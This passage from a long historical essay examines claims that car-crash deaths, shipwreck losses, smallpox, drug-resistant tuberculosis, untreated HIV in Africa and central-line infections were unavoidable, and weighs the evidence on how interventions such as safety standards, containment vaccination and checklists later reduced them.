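The comparison with an artillery shell is partly misleading, because most of a moving car's energy is in the car itself, and the crumpling metal can absorb it. A person weighing 75 kilograms accounts for only about 4% of the energy of Stonex's 4,000-pound car, and the seat belt and airbag need to absorb only that share. This works as long as the passenger compartment keeps its shape, which it did not when Stonex's test car hit the tree.

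Researchers understood some of this long before Gordon's speech. In 1942, the engineer Hugh DeHaven published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, and argued that they lived because whatever they landed on had given way and spread the force. Historians object that accounts of injury prevention often leave out a generation of early work and begin with William Haddon, whose division of a crash into phases became the basis of federal policy in the 1960s. Haddon and his colleagues encouraged this version. But New York's health commissioner had already called for an "epidemiology of accidents" in 1936. In 1949, a different John Gordon, an epidemiologist at Harvard, analysed injuries in terms of the victim, the object that caused the harm and the surroundings, as doctors did with infections.

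Researchers had been collecting data on injuries for decades before Haddon, so ignorance does not explain the delay in improving safety. Public health agencies mostly used the results to tell people to be careful. American deaths from accidents other than road crashes hardly changed, from 61,544 in 1941 to 59,058 in 1971, although the population grew by more than half.

In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the car industry in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which quoted Gordon's speech. A year later Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars, and the first ones took effect in January 1968. Officials then made some exaggerated claims of their own. *Some Trends and Views on New Car and Used Car Safety* (Brenner, 1968), a set of speeches by the deputy director of the new National Highway Safety Bureau, reported early signs that collapsible steering columns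 might cut drivers' deaths by as much as 80%. The government later estimated that the columns cut drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by 12%.

### Forty miles an hour, fifty years later

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, has crashed cars at 40 mph since 1995. IIHS's *Moderate overlap front* describes the test, in which a belted dummy sits in the driver's seat and 40% of the car's front hits a barrier. This represents two cars meeting at a little under 40 mph each. At first, most models rated poor or marginal. Now every model rates good in the original version of the test, according to IIHS's website, which The Autopian quotes. A good rating requires the driver's space to hold its shape and the dummy's sensors to show a low risk of serious injury. IIHS's *About our tests* reports that, in an analysis of 14 years of real crashes,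 drivers of models rated good were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of models rated poor.

The test differs from Dreisonstok's crash, in which she wore no belt and her van hit a pole rather than a barrier that crumples. Work Truck notes that the government's frontal test uses a rigid barrier across the full width of the car, but at 35 mph. A 40 mph crash involves about 30% more energy. IIHS's *Small overlap front* describes a harsher test that IIHS runs at 40 mph, in which a quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier. Protection also varies with the seat. Since 2022, the moderate overlap test has included a dummy in the back seat, and some models that protect the driver well have protected that dummy poorly.

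Even so, the court's claim covered *any* head-on collision at 40 mph, so one common type that belted drivers usually survive without severe injury is enough to refute it. The narrower claim about cars built in 1968 is harder to judge, because modern cars don't show what was practical then. But some evidence against it already existed. Brenner described a Swedish study of 28,000 crashes in which people without belts died at speeds as low as 12 mph, while nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt died below 60 mph. The belted survivors may still have had severe injuries, but the study should have made the court more cautious.

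Stonex's claim about higher speeds has held up better. In 2021, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, IIHS and the dummy maker Humanetics crashed three identical 2010 Honda CR-Vs at 40, 50 and 56 mph. At 40 mph, the driver's space stayed almost intact. At 56 mph, with about twice the energy, the front of the cabin collapsed and the dummy's sensors indicated severe neck injuries and probable leg fractures. Engineers have raised the speed at which people can expect to survive a crash without serious injury, but many people still drive faster than that every day.

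### How many lives?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the federal standards, estimated in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) that safer vehicles saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012 alone.

Kahane's method works backwards from real deaths. NHTSA's studies imply that if 1,000 drivers died in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 technology, collapsible steering columns would have saved 12.1% of them, leaving 879 deaths. Lap and shoulder belts would have saved 42% of those, leaving 510, and airbags 25.3% of the rest, leaving 381. So for every 381 belted drivers killed in frontal crashes in modern cars, Kahane inferred that another 619 had survived crashes that would have killed them in a 1960 car. He did similar calculations for each type of crash, seat and safety device.

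| Technology | Estimated lives saved, 1960–2012 |
|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 |
| Frontal airbags | 42,856 |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 |
| Safer dashboards and interior padding | 34,477 |
| Side protection, including side airbags | 32,288 |
| Child seats, bonded windscreens, stronger roofs and rollover airbags | 24,835 |
| Crash prevention: better brakes, stability control, reflective tape on trailers | 27,179 |
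| Prevention of fuel fires after a crash | 26 |

The first six rows add up to 561,460, the figure The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* gives for protection in the crash itself. Adding child seats, windscreens, roofs and rollover airbags brings the total to about 586,000, or 96% of all lives saved. Nearly all the benefit came from mitigation, which Gordon had called wishful thinking. Much of it also depended on behaviour. The largest jump, from 4,835 lives saved in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, came when states began requiring people to wear belts that many cars already had.

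Kahane calls part of the method "a leap of faith", since nobody can identify which people survived because of a seat belt. The estimate assumes that people would have driven as far and in the same way in more dangerous cars. He concedes that without safer cars, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, which would have saved some of the same people. The total also includes features that manufacturers introduced voluntarily, so it overstates what regulation achieved.

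Some of the fall in deaths had causes other than safer vehicles. Between 1960 and 2012, the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81%. Kahane attributed a 56% cut in risk to vehicles and a further 57% cut to everything else, including better roads, less drunk driving, faster medical care and an older driving population. The two cuts multiply (0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19), leaving 19% of the original risk.

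NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a newer estimate of more than 860,000 deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) put the cost over those years at about $1 trillion, including extra fuel for heavier cars. Savings on items such as medical care, lost work and property damage were $3.7 trillion, more than three times the cost, and the total rises to $17.3 trillion if one also puts a value on life and health.

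Car crashes still kill many people, even though the death rate has fallen. Deaths per 100,000 Americans fell from 22.7 in 1979 to 12.8 in 2022, according to ABC 17 News. NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was about 39,300 deaths, or 1.2 per 100 million miles driven, roughly a quarter of the 1960 rate. The total was still higher than in 1960 because Americans drive so much more. Strong cabins and airbags also do little for people outside the car. American drivers killed about 4,100 pedestrians in 2009 and more than 7,000 in 2023.

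### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that the new safety standards had saved no lives overall. He reasoned that drivers balance the risk of a crash against the benefits of driving fast or carelessly, so they take more risks when cars are safer. He claimed that this risk compensation offset virtually all of the safety gains, and that some of the harm from riskier driving fell on people outside the car.

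Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers. He then projected the rates up to 1972 and compared them with what happened. Engineering studies of the time implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the standards, but he found that the actual death rate was about what his model predicted. Somewhat fewer people had died inside cars and somewhat more pedestrians had died, as his theory implied. A comparison between states did not show the same shift.

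Kahane's figures suggest a simpler explanation for most of this result. He estimates that safety technology prevented only about 5% of potential deaths among people in cars and light trucks in 1972, because many older cars were still on the road and few people wore belts. Peltzman was looking for a 20% effect, and a 5% effect would be easy to miss in a projection that ran seven years past its data. The engineers had predicted too large a benefit too early, and the shortfall could be mistaken for drivers cancelling out the benefit.

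Later studies mostly found that drivers compensated only partly for the added protection, or not at all. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, compared cars that met the standards with older ones and estimated in 1981 that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978. That is probably too high, since Kahane's count for those years is about 14,000. In 1984, the economists Robert Crandall and John Graham found some signs of riskier driving, but the protection outweighed it. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state seat belt laws in 2003 and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless. They also found that belts saved considerably fewer lives than NHTSA assumed.

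Drivers seem more likely to compensate for a safety feature by taking more risks when they can feel its benefit as they drive. In a Munich taxi fleet in the 1980s, drivers of cabs with antilock brakes braked harder than drivers of cabs without them, and the two groups had about as many accidents. Drivers get no such feedback from a collapsible steering column, and few know whether their car has one.

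Kahane's estimate is not enough to settle the matter, because it assumes that driving did not change. But the measured death rate per mile fell by about 57% between 1983 and 2012. If drivers had cancelled out all the benefit of safer vehicles, then roads, medicine, sobriety and changes in who drives would have had to produce that whole fall. Drivers may well have offset some of the benefit, but it is very hard to believe that they offset all of it.

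### Lifeboats for all

A British parliamentary committee on saving life at sea had made a similar argument about ships in 1887. It reported that many passenger ships could not carry enough ordinary wooden boats for everyone without great inconvenience, that the crew would be too small to man them all, and that nobody could launch them in time if a ship sank very quickly. The committee still wanted the law to require enough boats and other equipment to give everyone on board the best chance in moderate weather.

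The rules that followed set the number of lifeboats by the ship's tonnage, and the scale stopped at 10,000 tons, so the *Titanic*, at more than 46,000 tons, was required to carry only 16. It carried 20, with room for 1,178 people. When it hit an iceberg in April 1912, about 2,200 people were on board, and roughly 1,500 of them died.

The transcript of the British inquiry records Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board of Trade's nautical adviser until 1911, defending the old lifeboat scale. He said he had found passenger shipping "the safest mode of travel in the world", and that new ships were stronger, with better watertight compartments. He added that liners followed well-chosen routes and carried wireless. He argued that more boats would clutter the decks and that owners would have to carry extra sailors with nothing to do except man them. He even thought that fewer boats might have saved more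 people on the *Titanic*, because passengers would have hurried to fill them.

Chalmers thought lifeboats for all were impractical and, because prevention had worked so well, unnecessary, but he did not claim they were impossible. His point about launching had some force. The early boats left partly empty, and the crew barely had time to launch the boats they had, although the ship took more than two and a half hours to sink. But crews can practise launching, and officers can fill the boats. Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, recommended better drills and enough places for everyone.

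In January 1914, an international conference in London adopted the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. The convention prohibited ships from carrying more people than their lifeboats and approved rafts could hold. It also required trained boat crews, required round-the-clock radio watches on many ships, and set up an ice patrol in the North Atlantic. The First World War kept the convention from coming into force as planned, but several countries adopted parts of it, and a new convention followed in 1929.

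Two disasters in 1915 showed that the old objections had some merit. The *Lusitania* had enough boats for everyone when a German submarine torpedoed it in May, but it leaned heavily to one side and sank in 18 minutes. The crew got only six of its 48 boats away safely, and nearly 1,200 people died. In July, the excursion steamer *Eastland* rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844. The historian George Hilton blamed the weight of lifeboats and rafts that the owners had added to an already unstable ship, partly in response to the *Titanic*.

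## Could smallpox be eradicated, and AIDS and resistant tuberculosis treated in poor countries?

In the mid-1960s, smallpox still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year, mostly in Asia, Africa and Brazil. A vaccine had existed since 1796, and richer countries had used it to end the disease's spread at home. But many experts doubted that anyone could eradicate smallpox, which means stopping all transmission worldwide for good. In the 1990s and early 2000s, officials and economists made similar claims about treating drug-resistant tuberculosis and HIV in poor countries, although doctors in rich countries were already treating both. Some thought treatment could not work there, others thought it cost too much, and many did not make clear which they meant.

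### The doubts of 1965 and 1966

In his 1965 book *Man Adapting*, the microbiologist René Dubos called the eradication of microbial disease "a will-o'-the-wisp", according to Today in Science History's *René Dubos Quotes*. Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who led the global smallpox campaign from 1966 to 1977, quotes a longer passage in *Smallpox Eradication* (1980). Dubos thought the technical difficulties hardly worth discussing. Even if eradication were possible, he wrote, the effort required would probably make it "economically and humanly unwise". He was more certain that it would fail because of human nature. In most of the world, he claimed, people would rather buy a smallpox vaccination certificate than take the vaccine, and could always find a doctor to sell them one. Henderson believed that most scientists agreed with Dubos.

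Marcolino Candau, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), was already overseeing a failing malaria campaign. D. A. Henderson, who led the smallpox campaign, said in an interview (*Smallpox*, Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2008) that Candau expected a second eradication campaign to fail and embarrass WHO, and asked for an American to run it so that the United States would share the blame. But Isao Arita, who later succeeded Henderson, remembered Candau defending the goal before WHO's Executive Board in 1966, according to *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020). Both accounts may be right. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the official history that Henderson and Arita co-wrote, reports that Candau told his regional directors of his doubts in private. He thought success would depend on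 each country's basic health services. In July 1966, the director of the South-East Asia office wrote that its countries were unlikely to eradicate smallpox "in the near future", but they did so nine years later.

The vote of May 1966 was about WHO's budget. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states set its policy, had adopted eradication as a goal in 1959 but had provided almost nothing to pay for it. Candau proposed a total WHO budget of $51.5 million, including $2.4 million for smallpox. It needed 58 votes, two-thirds of those cast, and got 60. The delegates had just rejected smaller budgets proposed by France and the United States. Even the Soviet Union, which had proposed the eradication programme in 1958, supported the French version, with only about $1 million for smallpox. Many rich countries opposed any large increase in WHO's budget, so the narrow margin is a poor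 measure of how many delegates thought eradication impossible. But according to the official history, many were sceptical in private.

### Why malaria made the doubts reasonable

WHO had started its malaria campaign in 1955 with a new insecticide, DDT. Most of the mosquitoes that carry malaria rest on a nearby wall after biting someone. If workers had sprayed the wall with DDT, the mosquitoes died before they could infect anyone else, and one spraying lasted for months. In the Venezuelan states with reliable records, malaria deaths fell from 173 per 100,000 people in the early 1940s to 2 in 1949.

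Under the malaria eradication plan, teams would spray every house twice a year for three to five years, and health workers would then find and treat the last patients. Governments and aid agencies spent about $1.4 billion on this between 1957 and 1967. From 1959 to 1966, WHO spent 27% of all the money available to it on malaria and 0.6% on smallpox.

By 1966, the malaria campaign was in trouble. WHO's experts reviewed 42 national programmes and found satisfactory progress in only 12. Most of the success had come in countries that were developing quickly or where mosquitoes did not breed all year. WHO had left most of sub-Saharan Africa out of the campaign from the start. Some mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, and the planners had neglected research into other methods because they thought their existing tools were enough.

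Some people had foreseen the problems. Wilbur Downs, who studied malaria in Mexico, warned in the early 1950s that the clay in adobe walls absorbed DDT and broke it down. By Downs's account, the campaigner Fred Soper responded by putting both hands round his neck and shaking him, and Downs's superiors later closed his project.

Eradication had also failed with three other diseases. Yellow fever turned out to infect wild animals in the jungle, where nobody could wipe it out. Henderson's late-1990s paper *Eradication* describes a campaign against yaws, a disfiguring infection that penicillin cures. Health workers treated 50 million people before surveys showed that many more had infections without visible symptoms. Hookworm returned because people kept picking it up from the soil. A sceptic in 1966 could reasonably expect smallpox eradication to meet an unforeseen obstacle too.

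The argument from malaria was still weaker than it looked, because smallpox does not need mosquitoes to spread. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister who proposed the programme, pointed instead to his country's experience with smallpox. The Soviet Union had ended the disease's spread across its huge and varied territory in 1936, and he thought other countries could do the same. WHO was also less absolute about malaria than Dubos. In 1969 Candau reported that global eradication of malaria was "theoretically possible" but would stay out of reach for many years because the methods were too laborious and expensive for poor countries.

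### Finding the cases and vaccinating around them

Until 1967, the smallpox strategy was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in each affected country. This worked in some places and failed in others. New Delhi reported vaccinating 120% of its population and then had its largest epidemic in a decade. A WHO committee responded in 1964 by raising the target to 100%.

The 1966 programme added a method called surveillance and containment. Every hospital and clinic sent in a weekly report of smallpox cases, even if it had seen none, and staff followed up with those that did not report. When a case appeared, a small team went to the village to confirm it and find out where the patient had caught the disease. The team vaccinated everyone nearby and searched for more patients. After each outbreak, officials also asked how their programme had missed it, and changed their methods if necessary.

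A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose that each patient would infect three other people, and that the team protects a fraction *f* of those three in time. Each patient then infects:

3 × (1 − *f*)

This is less than one, and the outbreak shrinks, if *f* is more than two-thirds. A mass campaign has to protect that share of people everywhere, including in every remote village, while a containment team has to do so only around known patients. In West Africa, one patient rarely infected as many as three people. The vaccine also often works when given within a few days of exposure, so the team has a little time.

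The first important test came in eastern Nigeria, under William Foege. Around the start of 1967, his team found a substantial epidemic in several communities of Ogoja Province, according to J. M. Lane. They had little vaccine or transport, so they vaccinated only where there were outbreaks. By June, smallpox had almost stopped in the region, although they had vaccinated only about 750,000 of its 12 million people, or 6%. Some of the others were already immune from earlier vaccination or infection, but by Henderson's account, the method worked even when fewer than half of the people were immune. A team under A. Ramachandra Rao then used it in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which had 50 million people, and stopped transmission in four or five months.

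In 1980, Henderson credited surveillance with the success of the whole smallpox campaign, but in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (2013), he and Klepac called a reliable, heat-stable vaccine "even more critical". In 1967, perhaps 80% or more of the vaccine intended for the programme was seriously substandard. By 1973, all of it met WHO's standards and could survive for a month at 37°C. A new forked needle needed only a quarter of the usual dose. Vaccinators learned to use it in 15 minutes and could vaccinate 500 people a day. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox through better vaccination before they had set up containment teams.

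### Searching every house in India

By September 1973, only Ethiopia and four Asian countries still had endemic smallpox, and India was doing badly. Clinic reports passed up through several layers of offices, which delayed and sometimes changed them. By the time a team arrived, the patients had often travelled elsewhere.

WHO and the Indian government decided to look for smallpox cases themselves. About 130,000 health workers searched whole states in periods of about ten days, visiting every village at first and eventually every house. They aimed to reach 90% of houses every two months, and containment teams followed them.

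One state had been reporting about 500 cases a week, and the searchers found 10,000. India then reported its highest number of cases in about 20 years, mainly because people were now counting them. Henderson called this "a black day", but the searches improved and the containment teams started to catch up. India had its last case a little more than 18 months after the first search.

The campaign also used force. The historian Paul Greenough has described coercion by vaccinators in South Asia and widespread resistance to them, so Dubos was right that many people would not cooperate willingly, but wrong that this would stop the programme. Bribery and false certificates were less of a problem when vaccinators came to the patient's village and could check for themselves.

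The last smallpox outbreaks were in Ethiopia and Somalia, and the last natural case occurred in the Somali town of Merka on 26 October 1977. The following year, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus, so there is still a small risk that smallpox could return.

### Who eradicated smallpox?

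By the official history's count, the number of countries and territories with endemic smallpox fell from 59 in 1959 to 31 in early 1967. Burma got rid of the disease in 1966 through vaccination and good rural health services. Before 1967, India and Pakistan had also run trial projects and started national campaigns, and Soviet factories supplied much of the vaccine. Bhattacharya and Campani argue that the familiar story leaves out much of this earlier progress and most of the people who did the work, because it gives most of the credit to a few Americans who worked out the right method in West Africa and taught it to everyone else.

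Even the new method drew on earlier work. In his 1958 report, Zhdanov recommended a system used in Leicester, England, where officials had quickly identified and isolated smallpox patients. Alexander Langmuir had developed disease surveillance at the US Communicable Disease Center from about 1950, and Henderson had worked under him. At the height of the programme, WHO had about 150 international staff in the field, while hundreds of thousands of people from the affected countries did most of the work. Indian officials kept firm control of India's campaign and often disagreed with foreign advisers.

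Sceptics in 1966 could already have seen from the earlier progress that poor countries were able to stop smallpox. The open question was whether all of them could do it at about the same time. The progress does not show that the old approach would have eradicated the disease. Countries that ended smallpox, such as Peru, kept being reinfected from Brazil and other neighbours, and officials' figures were too poor for them to tell how many cases there were.

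Henderson thought the campaign had succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins", helped by several strokes of political luck. International support came to about $98 million, twice the 1966 estimate. That was still less than the almost $150 million the United States alone had been spending each year on routine smallpox vaccination, which it could now stop.

### An unusually easy disease

Smallpox had a rare combination of traits that made it easier to eradicate. *Lessons and Benefits*, the final chapter of the official history, lists several. Patients had an obvious rash, and people with infections too mild to notice did not pass them on. No animal harboured the virus, nobody carried it for long, and anyone who survived was immune for life. In Indonesia, health workers could show schoolchildren a picture of the rash and ask which houses had it. The disease was also frightening enough for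 governments to pay attention.

Malaria and polio are much harder:

| | Smallpox | Polio | Malaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding infected people | Obvious rash | About 1 infected child in 200 is paralysed | Resembles other fevers, and some carriers have no symptoms |
| Spread | From person to person | From person to person, mostly unseen | Through mosquitoes, which can become resistant to insecticides |
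| Vaccine | One dose protects for ten years or more | Several doses, with no guarantee of protection | None in wide use until the 2020s, and protection is partial |
| Storage | A month at 37°C | Must stay cold | Must stay cold |

Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* gives similar tests for whether eradication is possible. There must be an effective measure against the disease and a practical way to diagnose it, and the germ must need humans to complete its life cycle.

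Governments began a global campaign against polio in 1988, when it was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year. For decades, Henderson had doubts about eradicating it. In 1980 he saw no disease other than smallpox that could be eradicated. By 1999 he was more hopeful, writing in *Lessons from the eradication campaigns* that polio could possibly disappear within a decade, but that neglecting research might prove a fatal mistake. He endorsed the polio campaign in 2011, according to Rorotoko's *On the continued appeal of disease eradication* (2011). Yet in the 2013 interview, guinea worm was the only disease he named that he could foresee anyone eradicating.

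Wild poliovirus is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2026, and it paralysed 99 people in 2024. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can also regain the ability to paralyse if it spreads among unvaccinated children, and it caused more cases that year than the wild virus. The campaign has so far failed to eradicate polio, but it has reduced cases by more than 99%. Someone who said in 1988 that polio could not be eradicated may yet turn out to be right, but would have been badly wrong to call a campaign against it pointless.

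Malaria shows the same difference, but far more harm remains. WHO estimated that it killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young African children. The death rate among people at risk has roughly halved since 2000, largely because of treated bed nets and better drugs, and dozens of countries have eliminated the disease. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* notes that experts still disagree about whether global eradication is feasible or even worth pursuing. Candau judged in 1969 that eradication was possible in theory but beyond the means then available, and his judgement has held up for more than half a century.

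### Resistant tuberculosis in Lima

Doctors normally cure tuberculosis with about six months of cheap drugs. Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis does not respond to the two most important ones, isoniazid and rifampicin. In the 1990s, patients had to take weaker, more toxic drugs instead, usually for 18 months or more, and these could cost over $10,000 per patient.

In reports from 1996 and 1997, WHO discouraged poor countries from treating resistant tuberculosis. It stated that effective treatment was often impossible there, that it was too expensive, and that it would take money and attention from patients with ordinary tuberculosis. The last argument was serious, because curing ordinary tuberculosis cost a small fraction as much and, when done properly, also prevented new resistance. But this did not help patients who already had resistant strains and could infect their families. In Peru,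 many such patients took the standard drugs repeatedly, which could make their infections resistant to even more of those drugs.

The American charity Partners In Health and its Peruvian sister organisation began treating patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis in the poor northern districts of Lima in 1996. Doctors tested each patient's bacteria and chose drugs that might still work. Community health workers visited patients at home to watch them take their medicine, help with side effects and provide food or other support when needed.

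In 2003, Carole Mitnick and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on the first 75 patients, whose infections were resistant to a median of six drugs. Of the 66 who completed at least four months of treatment, 55 (83%) were probably cured and five died during treatment. Leaving out the nine who stopped early makes the result look better, but even if none of them recovered, the cure rate was still 73%. The study was small and had no comparison group, but it didn't need one to test the claim that treatment could not work in a poor city, because hardly any of these patients could have expected to recover on drugs that had already failed.

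A cheaper programme that gave patients less individual care did less well. Peru's health ministry gave 466 patients with chronic tuberculosis, most of it resistant, the same set of drugs rather than tailoring treatment to each person. Pedro Suárez and colleagues reported in 2002 that the programme cured 48% of them, at a cost of about $2,400 a patient.

The drugs were expensive partly because of the advice. Few poor countries bought them, so manufacturers had little reason to make them cheaply, even though the patents on many had expired. From 2000, a WHO committee pooled orders from approved programmes and obtained some of the drugs for less than a tenth of their previous price. Doctors can now treat most patients with a six-month course of pills. WHO estimates that about 400,000 people developed tuberculosis resistant to rifampicin in 2023, but fewer than half that number started treatment,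 and about 150,000 died.

### HIV drugs in Africa

By 1996, doctors in rich countries could control HIV with combinations of antiretroviral drugs, which patients have to take for life. The drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year, and almost none of the roughly 25 million people with HIV in sub-Saharan Africa had them.

Andrew Natsios, head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), argued in June 2001 that large-scale AIDS treatment would not work in Africa. He said that Africa lacked the necessary doctors, roads and refrigeration, and that many Africans did not use clocks or watches and so could not take pills at set times. He wanted to spend the money on prevention. His concern about doctors and clinics was fair, but most of the drugs did not need refrigeration, and he offered no evidence about how well African patients took them.

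In 2006, Edward Mills and colleagues combined studies of about 12,000 patients in sub-Saharan Africa and 17,500 in North America, and found that 77% of the African patients took their drugs reliably enough, compared with 55% of the North Americans. The studies measured adherence in different ways, and the first Africans to get treatment may have been unusually motivated. The figures also leave out people who stopped coming to the clinic. In a 2007 review of African programmes, Sydney Rosen and colleagues found that only about 60% of patients were still in care after two years, partly because many had started treatment when already close to death. Programmes therefore had a real problem keeping patients in care, but patients' ability to tell the time was not an obstacle to treatment.

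The economists' case was much stronger because it held even if treatment worked. Elliot Marseille and colleagues calculated in 2002 that prevention in sub-Saharan Africa was at least 28 times as cost-effective as antiretroviral treatment. They argued that spending a fixed health budget on treatment instead of prevention would lead to more deaths. Andrew Creese and colleagues reviewed the evidence the same year and found that some prevention measures, such as safer blood transfusions and condoms for sex workers, could save a year of healthy life for as little as $1, while treatment cost hundreds of dollars or more.

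Those calculations were reasonable at the time, but three of the conditions behind them changed. The Indian company Cipla had offered a drug combination for $350 a year in 2001, and by 2023 the standard combination cost less than $45. The budget also grew, because donors paid for treatment with money they had never offered for prevention. In 2011, a large trial found that early treatment cut transmission to patients' partners by 96%, which meant that treatment was also effective prevention.

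### How many lives did PEPFAR save?

Much of the new money came from the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which President George W. Bush announced in January 2003. By September 2024, it was supporting treatment for 20.6 million people.

The US government credits PEPFAR with saving about 26 million lives. This figure comes from models that compare the actual epidemic with an imagined one without the programme. Nobody can observe what other donors and African governments would have done instead, so the figure depends on assumptions about it.

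Eran Bendavid and colleagues made a more direct estimate in 2012, using household surveys to compare adult death rates in nine African countries that PEPFAR focused on with those in 18 others. Between 2003 and 2008, annual deaths fell from 8.3 to 4.1 per 1,000 adults in the focus countries, and from 8.5 to 6.9 in the others. The second fall gives a rough idea of what would have happened without PEPFAR. After adjusting for other differences between the countries, they estimated that PEPFAR had reduced the odds of death by about 16% and prevented about 740,000 deaths by 2008. The focus countries were not chosen at random, so something other than PEPFAR might explain part of the gap. But within Tanzania and Rwanda, deaths also fell more in districts where PEPFAR did more.

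AIDS still killed about 630,000 people worldwide in 2024, down from a peak of about 2.1 million in 2004. Roughly nine million people with HIV were not on treatment. UNAIDS, the United Nations' AIDS programme, estimated that 94% of those on treatment had the virus under control.

In January 2025, President Trump froze almost all foreign aid, and many HIV clinics closed or sent staff home. A waiver soon allowed treatment to resume but excluded much of the prevention work. In July, the administration shut down USAID, which had run a large part of PEPFAR. Most people already on treatment seem to have kept getting their drugs through 2025. HIV testing and prevention suffered more, and UNAIDS reported steep falls in the number of people receiving preventive drugs in countries such as Burundi and Uganda. The United States began signing agreements in December 2025 under which it expects African governments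 to take over more of the cost.

Nobody yet has a reliable count of the resulting deaths, because many of the affected countries register deaths poorly and people can live for years after they stop treatment. UNAIDS projected in 2025 that permanently ending PEPFAR's support without a replacement would cause about four million additional deaths by 2029.

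## Were hospital infections, cot deaths and suicides unavoidable?

Some causes of death are less conspicuous than smallpox or AIDS. They kill people one at a time and at much the same rate every year, so it is easy to start treating that rate as fixed. In the twentieth century, many people thought this way about infections caught in hospital, suicide, and cot death, the sudden and unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. Cot death was the only one of the three that a leading professional body plainly declared impossible to prevent. In all three cases somebody found a measure that helped, but it has often been hard to tell how much of the later improvement the measure caused.

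### Infections from central lines

A central line is a thin tube that ends in a large vein close to the heart. Intensive care staff use it to give drugs and monitor patients, but bacteria can enter the blood along the tube. The resulting infections may have been killing up to 28,000 intensive care patients a year in the United States, according to *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006).

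The evidence that doctors thought these infections unavoidable is mostly retrospective. Chopra and Shojania (2012), in *Recipes for checklists and bundles*, wrote that the conventional wisdom for decades had been to see them "as inevitable complications of care", but named no one who had held this view. Infection Control Today (2010) reported that Peter Pronovost, who led the 2006 study, wanted hospital staff to give up the same long-held belief.

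Specialists writing in the 1980s were more careful. In September 1985, British and American experts met in Arizona to discuss whether hospital infection had a minimum rate that nobody could reduce. The foreword to their papers, *The Irreducible Minimum*, reported that hospitals had not reached it yet and described a mood of "tenacious optimism". One of the speakers, the Birmingham microbiologist Graham Ayliffe, thought that plastic isolators could almost eliminate the spread of infection between patients. But Ayliffe (1986), in *Nosocomial Infection*, judged that using these and similar techniques for every patient would be "impractical and too expensive" for the foreseeable future. His claim was about practicability and covered hospital infections in general. According to *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*, an American study had already found in 1985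 that intensive infection control programmes could cut these infections by up to 30%.

Pronovost's team found a much cheaper method than plastic isolators. In the Keystone project, launched in Michigan in October 2003, they asked doctors to follow five steps that the government already recommended: wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin if possible, and remove any line the patient no longer needed.

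The team also made these steps easier to follow and harder to skip. Hospitals put the supplies together on one cart. Staff used a checklist and could stop a doctor who missed a step, except in an emergency. Each unit received regular reports of its own infections. At first, only 19% of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the researchers wrote to the chief executives, 84% had it in stock.

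Of the 108 intensive care units that joined, 103 reported data. After 16 to 18 months, the average rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units were reporting no infections. The average was higher because some units still had many. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Pronovost and colleagues estimated a 66% fall in the rate.

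### England's rates were falling anyway

The Michigan study compared each unit's infection figures with its own earlier ones, so the difference combines the programme's effect with any long-term trend and any change in how staff counted infections. Pronovost's team acknowledged that this design made it harder to show what had caused the fall. They could not assign units at random, because all of them wanted to take part and to choose when to start. Another 48 units supplied no figures from before the programme, mostly because they had started it immediately. Excluding them did not weaken the result, but the study still had no comparison group.

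England's version, Matching Michigan, had a better design. It ran from April 2009 to March 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units, which joined in four groups, so the groups still waiting could serve as a comparison. The overall rate fell by about 60%, from 4.4 to 1.7 infections per 1,000 patient-days with a line. In a simple before-and-after study, this would have looked like a repeat of Michigan's result.

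But the rate was falling just as fast in units that had not yet joined. Each new group started at about the level the previous group had reached, and the decline did not speed up after the training. Infections that patients caught before reaching intensive care also fell, although the programme did not address them.

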